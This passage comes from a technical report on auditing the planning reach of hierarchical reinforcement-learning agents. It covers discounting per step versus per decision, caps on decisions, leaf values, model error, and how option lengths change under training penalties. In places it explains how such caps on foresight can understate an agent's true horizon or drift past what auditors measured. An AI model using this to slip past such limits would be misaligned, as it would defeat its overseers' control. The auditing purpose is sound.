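Harutyunyan and colleagues first tested the estimation result in the four rooms. To make durations vary widely, they had the hallway options take a random action half the time. They estimated where each option stops and how long it takes from a limited number of sampled runs, planned with the estimates, and measured how much value the resulting behaviour lost. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the loss was large for low values of γ_p, where bias dominated. At higher values, the loss followed the shape of the bound and fell as γ_p approached 1. The pattern faded as the number of samples grew, as one would expect if estimation noise caused it.

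The second experiment put the two-goal example on increasingly large grids. One goal gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 2, and the planner had only two sampled runs of each option from each state. The classical planner used γ_p below 1 and no discount per decision, while the time-dilated planner used γ_p = 1 and γ_d below 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues scored both with a discount factor of 1 − 10⁻⁸, which gives almost full weight to rewards millions of steps away. As the grid grew, the classical planner's score fell and the time-dilated planner's stayed the same. Planning with exact models gave the same pattern. This is the clearest demonstration of horizon multiplication through the discount, since the number of decisions stayed small while the distance in steps grew.

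In the third experiment, an agent learned by trial and error on a chain of states. It could go left for one large reward or right for several smaller ones with a larger total. Each of its two options moved in one direction until it reached a reward. Without noise, agents with γ_p above γ_r quickly learned to go right, even when γ_r was very low. With random rewards and a chance of getting stuck at each step, agents did best with a high γ_p and a middling γ_r. The published results use γ_d = 1 because changing it made no qualitative difference on this task. They therefore support weaker discounting of an option's duration, but they don't test the discount per decision.

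### Agents that stretch the discount without saying so

Many agents discount per decision, though their designers don't present this as a change to the discount. This usually happens when a designer gives a standard learning algorithm one entry per high-level choice. The algorithm still applies γ once per entry, but each entry now covers many steps.

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-level agent for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must fetch keys and open doors. The upper level picks a goal, such as a key or a ladder, and the lower level chooses actions until it reaches the goal or the game ends. The upper level's target for learning is

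the sum of game rewards over N steps + γ × the value of the best next goal,

where N here is the number of steps spent on the current goal. The factor is γ for any N. Kulkarni and colleagues do mention, in one sentence, that the discounting runs over sequences of goals and not over lower-level actions. Since a goal has no time-out, a single factor of γ can cover the rest of the game.

The stretch is easier to calculate for HIRO, a two-level agent that Nachum, Lee and colleagues trained to steer a simulated four-legged robot (*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Both levels use γ = 0.99. The lower level discounts every step, so its horizon is 100 steps. The upper level sums the rewards between one goal and the next and applies γ once per goal. If each goal lasts ten steps, the interval at which they updated the upper level, its horizon is 100 goals, or 1,000 steps.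 Episodes last 500 steps, so the upper level gives substantial weight even to rewards at the end of an episode.

Action repeat also lengthens HIRO's horizons, though less visibly. The simulator advances in ticks of 0.02 seconds and repeats each action for five ticks. If a tick is the primitive step, the lower level's horizon is 500 ticks, or ten seconds, and the upper level's is 5,000 ticks, or 100 seconds. Applying the same γ of 0.99 at every tick would give a horizon of two seconds.

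Repeating actions lengthens the horizon in time steps for any agent that discounts once per chosen action. An Atari program that holds each action for four frames, like Huang and colleagues', would have a horizon of 100 actions, or 400 frames, with γ = 0.99 per action. Each action is then a four-step option under per-decision discounting, although few people would describe it that way.

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar construction in an agent called Director, whose upper level picks a goal every eight steps. This level trains on every eighth state of an imagined run, with the rewards summed over each block of eight steps. Any discount applied once per entry of this shortened run covers eight steps, so an auditor needs to check where the code applies the discount.

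#### A recent case, and a misreading of it

*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used per-decision discounting to help agents reach distant goals. Its method, OTA, learns values from recorded behaviour by treating every n steps of a recording as one option. Each option that ends short of the goal has a reward of −1, and γ is applied once per option. For a simulated humanoid walking through mazes, γ was 0.995 and n was 20, so the horizon was 200 decisions, or 4,000 steps, the maximum episode length in the largest maze. Discounting every step with the same γ would have given a horizon of 200 steps.

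OTA greatly improved the results. On one set of recordings from the largest maze, its success rate was 92 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an earlier two-level method, which discounts every step. Ahn and colleagues say that OTA shortens the effective horizon, meaning the number of decisions between the agent and its goal. But measured in primitive steps, OTA's discount horizon is twenty times longer.

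They also tested whether a longer horizon alone was enough by giving the earlier method a per-step discount factor of γ^(1/n). At γ = 0.995 and n = 20, this factor is about 0.99975, which again gives a horizon of about 4,000 steps. On a harder set of recordings from the same maze, this version succeeded 2 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for OTA. With single-step updates, the learned values were too noisy over long distances for the agent to tell from them whether it was getting closer to the goal. A horizon calculated from the discount therefore indicates which rewards an agent has reason to pursue, but the agent may still pursue them poorly. The comparison changed the discount only in the earlier method, so it can't show how much of OTA's gain came from applying γ once per option.

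Later descriptions can get the rule wrong. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) summarises OTA with a factor of γ raised to the power of the option's length, which is per-step discounting, but OTA's own equation has a plain γ. For the humanoid, using the wrong factor reduces the calculated horizon from 4,000 steps to about 210, so the original equation or the code is a safer basis for calculating an agent's horizon.

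### Planning without a discount

Some planners have no discount at all. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, adapted options to tasks that continue forever and in which the agent tries to maximise its average reward per primitive step. The value of an option is then

q(s, o) = E[R − r̄L + max q(s′, o′)],

where R is the total reward collected during the option, L is its length in steps, r̄ is the average reward per step under the best policy, and the maximum is over the options available next.

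An option's value is reduced by the reward rate r̄ for each step it takes. In one version of the four rooms, the agent repeatedly travels to a goal 16 steps away for a reward of 1, so the best possible rate is 1/16 per step. At that rate, the deduction for a fifty-step option is about 3.1, and the option is worth choosing only if it brings in at least that much reward, directly or by leading to a better state. The deduction grows in proportion to the delay, but the reward at the end is not discounted, so a reward ten thousand steps away can determine what the agent does now.

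The agent can still prefer the smaller of two rewards. If it returns to the start after each one, it compares reward per step, so it would choose a reward of 1 every 10 steps over a reward of 2 every 30. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the method fails when reaching either goal ends all further reward. Every policy then has a long-run average of zero, and the agent has no basis for choosing.

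The most direct version of the algorithm multiplies any error in r̄ by the option's length, so long options made learning unstable. Wan and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate of each option's mean length and divide every update by it. In their tests, agents with both hallway options and single actions learned faster than agents with single actions alone. An auditor can also use the length estimates to see how long each option lasts on average from each state, much as with the expected-length model.

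### Whether the cap or the discount binds

A cap on decisions and a discount both limit how far ahead a planner looks, and the limit that applies is whichever is shorter in primitive steps. A cap of N decisions lasting d steps each allows N × d steps. A discount factor of γ gives a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps if the planner applies it at every step, and d/(1 − γ) steps if the planner applies it at every decision.

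For the household robot, with N = 10 and d = 50, the cap allows 500 steps. The last column of the table gives the share of the total weight that lies beyond the end of the plan, assuming that every step offers the same reward and that per-decision discounting weights rewards within an option equally. The share is γ^(N × d) for per-step discounting and γ^N for per-decision discounting.

| Discounting | γ | Discount horizon | Reach under the cap | What binds | Weight beyond the plan |
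|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per step | 0.99 | 100 steps | 500 steps | The discount | 0.7% |
| Per step | 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 500 steps | The cap | 61% |
| Per decision | 0.99 | 5,000 steps | 500 steps | The cap | 90% |
| Per decision | 0.999 | 50,000 steps | 500 steps | The cap | 99% |

With per-step discounting, longer options make the cap less important. At γ = 0.99, two fifty-step options cover the discount horizon, and at γ = 0.999 it takes twenty. With per-decision discounting, d cancels out, so the cap binds whenever N is smaller than 1/(1 − γ), however long the options are. An average-reward planner has no discount horizon, so only the cap applies.

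When a planner discounts every step but can only look a fixed number of decisions ahead, options can still extend how much of the future it takes into account. At γ = 0.99, ten single actions cover less than 10 per cent of the total discount weight, while ten fifty-step options cover more than 99 per cent. The discount horizon is 100 steps in both cases, but a planner limited to ten single actions can't use most of it.

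The discount is also a softer limit than the cap. At γ = 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away has 0.66 per cent of its full weight, so it can outweigh an immediate reward only if it is more than about 150 times as large. A cap excludes all rewards beyond the end of the plan, whatever their size, unless the planner adds an estimate of later reward at that point.

Changing the discounting rule can therefore matter a great deal even when the cap and the options stay the same. If the robot's designers switched from per-step to per-decision discounting at γ = 0.99, its plans would still have ten decisions and cover 500 steps. But a reward just after the tenth option would keep 90 per cent of its undiscounted value instead of 0.66 per cent, and an auditor who checked only N and d would miss the change.

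## Correcting the figure for model error and for value estimates

The household robot's ten fifty-step options nominally cover 500 primitive steps. This figure may overestimate how far ahead the robot can plan, because its model becomes unreliable after 200 steps or because none of its options leads where it needs to go. The figure may also be too low, even for the same planner, if the value estimate at the end of the plan or the training behind an option already accounts for rewards well beyond step 500.

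### Four sources of loss when planning with options

Mann, Mannor and Precup (2015), in *Approximate Value Iteration with Temporally Extended Actions*, proved a bound that separates the benefit of longer options from their cost. Their algorithm is a form of value iteration for environments with too many states to list. At each iteration it samples some states, simulates every available option from each one, and fits a function to the resulting values. After K iterations, the planner picks whichever option these values favour. Its loss, the return it misses compared with the best possible policy, is at most the sum of four terms:

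loss ≤ option loss + fitting error + sampling error + convergence error.

The convergence error comes from stopping after K iterations. For the average loss over starting states, it is

γ^(d_min(K + 1)) · 2‖V − V₀‖ / (1 − γ)².

Here V₀ is the initial guess at the values, V is the value of the best policy that uses only the options, and ‖V − V₀‖ is the largest gap between the two in any state. The shortest mean duration of any option, over all starting states and stopping places, is d_min. The exponent is the number of decisions times a duration, so it is a reach in primitive steps.

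At γ = 0.99, the power of γ falls to 1 per cent when the exponent reaches about 458. This takes about 458 iterations with single actions and about 23 with twenty-step options. Bringing the whole term down to 1 per cent of the initial gap takes longer, because the factor 2/(1 − γ)² is 20,000 at this discount. The planner needs 1,443 iterations with single actions or 72 with options, still a ratio of twenty to one.

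The saving in computation may be smaller. If the simulator runs each option one action at a time, 23 iterations of twenty steps take 460 simulated steps per sample, about as many as before. But the planner fits its value function 23 times instead of 458, and Mann and colleagues note that fitting can take much more computation than simulation.

The other three terms don't shrink as K grows. The sampling error depends on how many simulations the planner runs. The fitting error depends on how closely the fitted function can match the updated values. It is proportional to γ^d_min, so at γ = 0.99 it falls by about 17 per cent when the shortest duration rises from one step to twenty.

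The option loss is the gap in value between the best policy available with single actions and the best one available with only the given options. For example, hallway options alone can't reach a goal in the middle of a room. More decisions or iterations would not reduce this loss, so there may be no good plan even within a reach of 500 steps.

Adding the single actions to the set removes this loss but reduces d_min to 1, so the basic guarantee goes back to 458 iterations. Mann and colleagues showed that the planner can recover much of the speed if its value estimates start too low and stay too low. If a near-optimal twenty-step option is available in every state, about 23 iterations are enough again. If the agent may need four decisions to reach a state with such an option, about 96 are enough. The faster guarantee does not hold when the estimates are too high, which fits the earlier finding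 that long options slowed value iteration when it started from high values.

### How model error shortens the useful horizon

The bound assumes that the planner can simulate the real environment. Most planners have to learn a model from limited data, and Jiang and colleagues showed that a planner with such a model can do better by looking less far ahead. Write H for the planner's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and H* for the longer horizon that the task calls for. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

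(H* − H) · R_max + 2H² · R_max · √(log(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n),

where R_max is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the data include each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon H, given the rewards, for some set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as H approaches H*. The second is the loss from planning with an imperfect model, and it grows with H. A longer horizon multiplies the effect of each error and raises Π, which gives the planner more policies that look good only because of gaps in the data. Doubling the horizon at least quadruples the second term, and quadrupling the data only halves it, so keeping the term constant while doubling the horizon takes at least sixteen times as much data.

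Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions each, and scored every policy at γ = 0.99. With little data, the loss was lowest at an intermediate γ, and the best γ rose as the data increased. When they scored the same policies inside the learned model, a longer horizon always looked better, so a planner can't use its own forecast of its return to detect that its horizon is too long.

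Model errors also build up within a single plan, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, use a simple recursion for this. If eₕ is the error after h predictions, then

eₕ₊₁ ≤ L · eₕ + ε,

where ε is the largest error in a single prediction and L is the most by which the model can magnify an existing error. With L = 1.05, the error after ten predictions can be up to 12.6 times ε, and after fifty, up to 209 times.

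Options reduce the number of predictions, but they make a plan more accurate only if the option model is more accurate than the chain of predictions it replaces. A model that predicts five steps at once may have a larger ε and a larger L. If its errors are as large as those from chaining five one-step predictions, the total error after fifty steps is the same. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, chained short predictions of a robot arm's movements were more accurate up to one second ahead, but a single long prediction was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds.

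A model's accuracy can also vary across an environment. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) therefore sets a separate planning horizon for each state, based on the largest cumulative model error around it. A single figure for how far such a planner can usefully look ahead would be an average or a worst case.

### How far recent planners get

Measurements from 2026 show how far calculated reach can exceed usable reach. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares a flat planner, which chains five-step predictions, with a two-level planner on PushT, the block-pushing task. The flat planner's plans were always long enough to cover the whole distance to the goal.

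| Steps to the goal | Reach of the flat plan | Flat planner's success | Two-level planner's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 75 | 75 | 17% | 61% |

If usable reach means the distance at which a planner still succeeds half the time, the flat planner reaches a little over 50 steps, although its plans cover 75, and the two-level planner reaches more than 75. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because a flat model slightly larger than the two-level one succeeded only 35 per cent of the time at 50 steps and 15 per cent at 75. But in tests by Zhao and colleagues, the two-level planner solved only 31 per cent of PushT tasks with goals 100 steps away, and their improved version solved 41 per cent.

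*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because its planners had similar reaches but divided them into different numbers of decisions. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a goal in a maze, on average 82 steps away. All four planners faced the same 50 tasks with three random seeds, and the researchers chose each planner's settings under the same compute limit. The table gives each planner's plan at the start of an episode.

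| Levels | Decisions at the top level | Steps per decision | Reach | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5 | 115 | 18% |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 39% |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 40 | 120 | 63% |

The planner that made five long decisions succeeded four times as often as the one that made 23 shorter ones, even though it planned slightly fewer steps ahead. The fall from 73 to 63 per cent is small compared with the variation between seeds, so it is weak evidence that four levels are too many.

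Zhang and colleagues' PushT results are stronger evidence against very long decisions. Success rates were 40, 45, 17 and 0.7 per cent with one, two, three and four levels respectively. They think a shortage of training data is the likely cause. Their model needs unbroken recordings of at least 121 steps to learn forty-step predictions, and PushT recordings average only 125, so the four-level model had 14 per cent as many training clips as the flat one. The data can thus limit the length of the options the planner can model, even if the robot could carry out longer ones.

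Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, planned over whole policies trained beforehand to reach given goals. Their model predicts where a policy will have taken the agent after a random delay, and each policy in a plan had an effective horizon of 50 to 100 steps. On long maze and block-moving tasks, planning over sequences of policies succeeded about three times as often as planning single actions, an average relative gain of 201 per cent. The gain over repeatedly choosing one policy to follow to the end was 89 per cent.

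A threefold gain can be small in absolute terms when the baseline is close to zero, since a rise from 1 to 3 per cent is threefold, as is one from 30 to 90. The policy planner also looked further ahead. It assumed that the agent would follow the last policy for the rest of the episode, whereas the action planner ignored everything after its last predicted action. The comparison shows that planning over long behaviours works much better on these tasks, but some of the gain may come from looking further ahead and some from making better use of that longer horizon.

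In the same experiments, the result for the biggest maze looks like a large option loss. Three of the five kinds of policy never reached the goal on their own, and planning over them raised success to only 1 to 3 per cent. On the task with four blocks, three kinds also failed every time on their own, but planning raised their success to between 39 and 76 per cent. An option's success rate on the whole task is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be in a plan.

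### Testing whether the figure is too high

One can test how far ahead the model predicts by feeding it the actions from a recording it was not trained on and comparing its predictions with what happened. A useful baseline is the prediction that nothing will change. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, ran this test on a model of a simulated dot moving between two rooms. The model's error was 9 per cent of the baseline's at 25 steps and 19 per cent at 75, which was close to the most steps the recordings allowed. The planner looked only 25 steps ahead, so the model could predict at least three times as far ahead as the planner looked.

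The second test is to change how far ahead the planner looks while keeping its model fixed, because a slightly wrong prediction can still be good enough for planning. The planner's usable reach on a task is the lookahead at which performance stops rising. *HaM-World* (2026) did this test on four simulated control tasks and found that the best lookahead was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the normal setting of six, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

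To detect option loss, one can add single actions to the option set and give the planner enough computation to use them. If the return rises substantially, the original options could not express a good plan. Otherwise, the problem may be in the search. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* separated these causes on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup or a box and put it elsewhere. The flat planner failed every time, but with the same model it succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the researchers also gave it a picture of the arm at the point of grasping as an intermediate goal.

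This last result shows why it is risky to use a low usable reach as a safety limit. The model could already predict the consequences of the actions, and one picture per task was enough to make long plans work. A planner that fails beyond 50 steps may succeed at 100 after a small change to its search, its options or the way it scores the end of a plan. The calculated reach is a safer limit, unless the calculation leaves out some of the planner's foresight.

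### Leaf values

A planner that stops looking after N decisions often adds a *leaf value*, an estimate of all the reward that will follow. With per-step discounting, the value of a plan is then

discounted rewards during the plan + γ^reach × V(s_end),

where s_end is the state in which the plan ends. V usually comes from training, and it has a horizon of its own.

Suppose the robot can make only one decision, between two fifty-step options. Its planner uses γ = 0.99. Option A earns nothing while it runs, but leads to a state from which the robot will earn 10 after another 200 steps. Option B earns 1 after 40 steps and nothing later. The table shows how the planner scores them.

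| End of the plan | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaf value | 0 | 0.67 | B |
| Leaf value trained with γ = 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.67 | A |
| Leaf value trained with γ = 0.999 | 4.95 | 0.67 | A |

In every row, the plan has one decision and covers 50 steps. In the last two rows, a reward 250 steps away determines the choice. If the leaf values were perfect, the cap on decisions would not matter, because choosing the first option with the highest total of its own reward and the true value of what follows already gives the best policy that the options allow.

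A tighter cap on the number of decisions also increases the influence of the leaf value. With per-step discounting at γ = 0.99, cutting the cap from ten fifty-step options to one raises the leaf value's weight from under 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. Under per-decision discounting, the weight is high in both cases. The main effect of cutting the number of decisions to limit foresight may therefore be to make the choice depend more on the leaf value and less on the search.

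Singh tested the effect of changing only the leaf estimate. The planner always looked 25 steps ahead, and had to move the dot to positions that the recorded dot reached either 25 or 100 steps later. It first scored the end of each plan by how closely the model's internal description of the predicted state matched that of the goal. With this score, it reached 94 per cent of the nearer goals and 26 per cent of the farther ones. Singh then replaced the score with an estimate of how many steps remained to the goal, learned from the number of steps between pairs of frames in the recordings. With this estimate, the planner reached 98 per cent of the goals at both distances.

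The 100-step goals could be reached in fewer than 100 steps, because the recorded dot had not taken the shortest route. The improved planner typically arrived in 24 to 49 steps, so the new estimate extended its foresight to about twice its 25-step lookahead, not four times. The experiment used only one environment and 50 attempts per condition. Even so, an auditor who measured the lookahead before and after the change would have found 25 steps both times.

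Leaf values also depend on the model's accuracy, because the planner applies them to predicted states. With a second, less accurate model, the learned estimate's average error was 74 per cent larger on predicted states than on real ones. After Singh trained the estimate on both kinds of state, it raised success at the longer distance only from 14 to 34 per cent. Using a simpler measure, the straight-line distance between the predicted position and the goal, raised success to 70 per cent. Model error can therefore reduce how much further ahead a leaf value lets the planner look, much as it shortens the plan itself.

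### Values learned past a time limit

Whether an agent trained only in short episodes has a short horizon depends on how the training treats the end of an episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes tasks that really end at the time limit from those that the trainer interrupts. If the task really ends, the agent should know how much time is left. If the limit exists only for convenience in training, the paper recommends *partial-episode bootstrapping*, which adds the estimated value of the last state as if the episode had continued.

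For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, γ is 0.99 and training episodes last 100 steps. If the task ends at the limit and the agent knows the time, the correct value is

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 63.4

at the start of the episode, and 1 at the last step. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the value satisfies

V = 1 + 0.99V,

so V = 100 at every step, the same as in a task that never ends. The agent has learned an unlimited value from episodes of 100 steps.

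The method works because bootstrapping can pass values from one episode to another. In one episode, the agent may learn that a state is valuable because a reward lies 80 steps beyond it. Another episode may end in that state after 100 steps, and bootstrapping then carries the value back to the start of that episode. The agent can therefore learn to pursue a reward 180 steps away without ever taking all 180 steps in one episode.

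The same procedure works for interruptions other than time limits, and a leaf value serves the same purpose when a cap on decisions cuts off a plan. Short training episodes are therefore not evidence of a short horizon. An auditor has to check the training target for the last step of an interrupted episode. If the target includes γ times the value of the next state, the horizon extends past the cut-off.

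### Foresight inside an option

An option can also look further ahead than the planner that starts it. Its policy may have been trained to reach a distant goal, and this training influences every action the option takes, even if it stops long before the goal.

Suppose an option has a time-out of 20 steps and begins at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a reward of 1 after 20 steps, and the right branch to a reward of 5 after 400. If the option's policy comes from training with γ = 0.999, the left branch is worth 0.98 and the right one 3.35, so the option turns right. With γ = 0.99 the values are 0.82 and 0.09, and it turns left. In both cases the planner makes one decision with a reach of 20 steps. It doesn't compare the branches, because training has already fixed which one the policy takes.

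The option stops after 20 steps, 380 steps short of the larger reward. If the planner keeps choosing the same option, perhaps because it finds no nearby reward that would favor another, the robot reaches the larger reward in twenty decisions. It follows a 400-step route from the start, even though no single plan extends beyond 20 steps.

Farebrother and colleagues' policies show how much foresight an option can contain. In the medium-sized maze, their best kind of policy reached the goal 94 per cent of the time with or without a planner, so a cap on the planner's decisions would have had little effect there. In the biggest maze, the same kind of policy succeeded 42 per cent of the time alone and 79 per cent with the planner.

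### Testing whether the figure is too low

One can test for foresight from the leaf value by setting it to zero and rerunning the planner on the same decisions. If the planner's choices change, they depended on the leaf value. Zero is better than another constant because any other constant would be discounted less after a short option than after a long one. The test also gives an early indication of how much performance would drop if someone later truncated the leaf value as a remedy.

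A second test measures how far the extra foresight extends. The auditor changes something beyond the end of the plan, such as closing a door on the way to a known reward, and checks whether the first decision changes. If the household robot's plan covers 500 steps, the door might be 600 steps away. Repeating the test at 800, 1,000 and 2,000 steps gives an estimate of how far ahead events still affect the robot's present choices.

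A learned value or policy responds only to what it has encountered in training and can observe now. If the auditor places a new reward at step 600, the robot may not respond to it because nothing in its training connected that place with a reward. The robot would then pass the test but still pursue distant rewards that it was trained on. The auditor should therefore make a change that involves a familiar reward and is visible in the robot's current observations, or retrain the value function after making the change.

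Testing an option requires running it without the planner. A fork like the one in the corridor works well, with a small reward nearby and a larger one placed farther away in each trial. The farthest distance at which the option still turns towards the larger reward shows how far ahead it was trained to look. If it turns towards a reward 400 steps away, its horizon is at least 400 steps, even though its 20-step time-out limits how long it acts before the planner can intervene.

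## Checking whether options grow longer when decisions are limited

The household robot has a reach of 500 steps as long as its options last fifty steps each. Further training can change their length, and a cap on decisions may itself make them longer. An auditor who measured fifty-step options in January might find hundred-step options in June, which would double the reach to 1,000 steps even though the cap is still ten decisions.

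### Why a cap can favour longer options

If a large reward is 600 steps from the robot, a plan of ten fifty-step options ends 100 steps short of it, so a plan that heads towards the reward scores no better than one that ignores it. Ten sixty-step options would reach it. If training adjusts the options to increase the return from the planner's choices, it can do so by making them longer.

Training can lengthen options to sixty steps gradually. If each option stops with probability 0.02 after every step, its mean duration is 50 steps, and about 24 per cent of ten-option plans last more than 600 steps. Lowering the probability to 0.018 raises the mean to about 56 steps and the share of plans longer than 600 steps to 36 per cent. Most training methods make small adjustments of this kind, and each such reduction in the stopping probability makes the reward more likely.

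The argument applies only if training can change when options stop, and does so to increase reward. An engineer may instead set the stopping point by hand, with a rule such as "stop at the doorway". Training may also choose stopping points for other reasons. For example, *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains options to stop where their outcome is predictable, and keeps this separate from learning to earn reward. In either case, a cap on decisions would not directly push options to become longer.

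The options' training must also depend on the reward the capped planner collects. If each option learned to reach its own goal before the planner existed, rewards beyond the cap had no influence on it. Replanning also weakens the pressure to lengthen options. A robot that replans after every option can move towards a distant reward for two options until the reward is within the cap, and a leaf value may lead it to do so. The pressure is strongest when the cap covers a whole episode, because the agent then loses any reward it has not reached when its decisions run out.

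The benefit of longer options also has to outweigh their risk. Klissarov and colleagues note that choosing less often saves computation at each step but increases the risk of staying with a poor option. Discounting can also remove the incentive to lengthen options. At γ = 0.99 per step, a reward 600 steps away has only 0.24 per cent of its full weight, so training would gain little by extending the plan to include it.

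### Why learned options often shrink

When decisions are free, learned options usually drift the other way. The standard method for learning them from reward is option-critic, which adjusts each option's actions and its stopping probabilities together. At each state it compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing with the current option, with V(s), the value of choosing again:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s).

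Training lowers the stopping probability where A is positive and raises it where A is negative. In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), options trained this way in a four-room grid were most likely to stop near the doorways, where a human designer might also have ended them.

Later experiments often found options that stopped after almost every step. According to *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017), options trained only for return tend to disappear in the long run because single actions can solve any MDP optimally. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, identified a more specific cause. If V(s) is the value of the best available option, no option's advantage over V(s) can be positive, so training can raise stopping probabilities but never lower them.

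Liu and Jing also forced every option to stop after one step, to test whether longer options helped. The agent needed an average of 963 steps to reach the goal with one option and 122 with eight. Agents that learned when to stop improved by almost the same amount, from 963 steps to 117. The benefit came from having other options available when one chose badly. A typical option had settled on a bad action in about three-fifths of states, but the chance that every option had done so in the same state fell from 59 per cent with one option to 4 per cent with eight.

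The same collapse in a planner with a capped number of decisions would cut its reach from 500 steps to ten, and the planner would lose return if it depended on long options to find distant rewards. Option-critic agents lose no foresight when their options shrink, because they act on learned values without searching ahead. Their collapse is therefore weak evidence against the argument that options grow longer when decisions are limited.

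### Charging for each decision

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, made decisions costly. They reasoned that choosing an option takes more computation than following one, and subtracted a *deliberation cost*, η, from the agent's reward whenever an option stopped. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, its average cost per step is

(1 − γκ)η.

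At γ = 0.99, the penalty is η per step for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.03η per step for an option with κ = 0.98, which lasts 50 steps on average.

During training, η acts as a margin. The stopping probability rises only where

A(s, o) + η < 0,

which means that choosing again must be better than continuing by more than η.

Before introducing this penalty, Harb and colleagues described the problem as maximising return while keeping the expected total cost of decisions below a limit. They replaced the limit with the penalty because the constrained problem took a lot of computation to solve and didn't suit their learning method. In constrained optimisation generally, a limit has the same effect as a penalty whose weight is positive when the limit binds and zero when it doesn't. Their limit applied to an average, however, so individual episodes could still contain many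 decisions.

The deliberation cost has its own discount factor, λ. With λ = 0, the agent considers only the cost of the present decision. With λ = γ, it discounts future deliberation costs at the same rate as future rewards, so it can account for the possibility that one switch now may avoid several later. But later costs are harder to predict, so a larger λ does not guarantee better results.

Harb and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games. When η was zero, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100 per cent and every option lasted one step. Raising η lowered this probability, though by different amounts in different games, because the effect depends on how large η is compared with the game's rewards. In *Amidar*, where the player moves around a grid of paths, options with a positive η lasted many steps and mostly stopped at intersections. The table shows some of the final scores.

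| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| η = 0.01, λ = 0 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| η = 0.02, λ = 0 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| η = 0.03, λ = 0 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| η = 0.01, λ = γ | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| η = 0.02, λ = γ | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |

With λ = 0, the two smaller decision penalties improved the score in every game. The largest penalty lowered the score in *Breakout*, and the results with λ = γ were erratic. Penalizing decisions reliably lengthened options, but the effect on the score depended on the game and the size of the penalty.

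Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) measured option durations directly in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*. They trained agents in the four rooms with several kinds of penalty, including one that shrinks as an option gets longer. Their method learns a penalty based on how much better the current option is than the best alternative, so the penalty for leaving an option is small once it has stopped being useful. The last column shows the mean duration multiplied by a cap of ten decisions.

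| Charge for stopping an option | Mean duration | Steps to the goal | Mean reach of ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 26.6 | 15 |
| Fixed, η = 0.005 | 1.73 | 33.0 | 17 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 2.33 | 30.2 | 23 |
| Shrinks with the option's duration | 27.28 | 68.7 | 273 |
| Based on the best alternative | 2.99 | 19.1 | 30 |

Ten decisions would cover either 15 or 273 steps, depending on one training choice. The longest options also made the agent take more than twice as many steps to reach the goal as an agent with no charge. This kind of inefficiency could stop options from growing under a cap. But the agent still reached the goal in every test episode, so measuring only success would have missed both the longer options and the longer routes.

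### Longer options inside a language model

Similar penalties also work in large models. Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, applied them to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. Each layer contains 32 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses four of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The four change at almost every token, which slows the model down if the experts don't all fit in a graphics processor's memory.

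Shen and Henderson treat a set of allowed experts as an option and each token as a primitive step. A small controller in every layer determines when to replace the set, and each replacement incurs a penalty of η. The table gives results for sets of 16 experts on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The number of tokens per set is one divided by the switch rate, so it is a rough average over layers.

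| Model | Switch rate | Tokens per set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | 1.7 | 71.5% |
| η = 0.02 | 4.1% | 24 | 64.0% |
| η = 0.03 | 1.3% | 77 | 58.5% |
| η = 0.04 | 1.2% | 83 | 55.0% |

The smallest penalty made options about fourteen times longer and kept roughly 90 per cent of the original accuracy. The pattern was the same on two tests of general knowledge. With only eight experts per set, switch rates on MATH fell from 79 per cent to between 5 and 9 per cent, but accuracy dropped to 27.5 per cent or less.

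Shen and Henderson ran each setting once, and their options control which parts of the network are available, not how far ahead it plans. The experiment is still evidence of how easily option lengths can change, because they started from a finished model and evaluated the 16-expert versions after only 120 training steps. An auditor therefore can't assume that option lengths will stay fixed after the main training run.

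### Designing options to fit a planning budget

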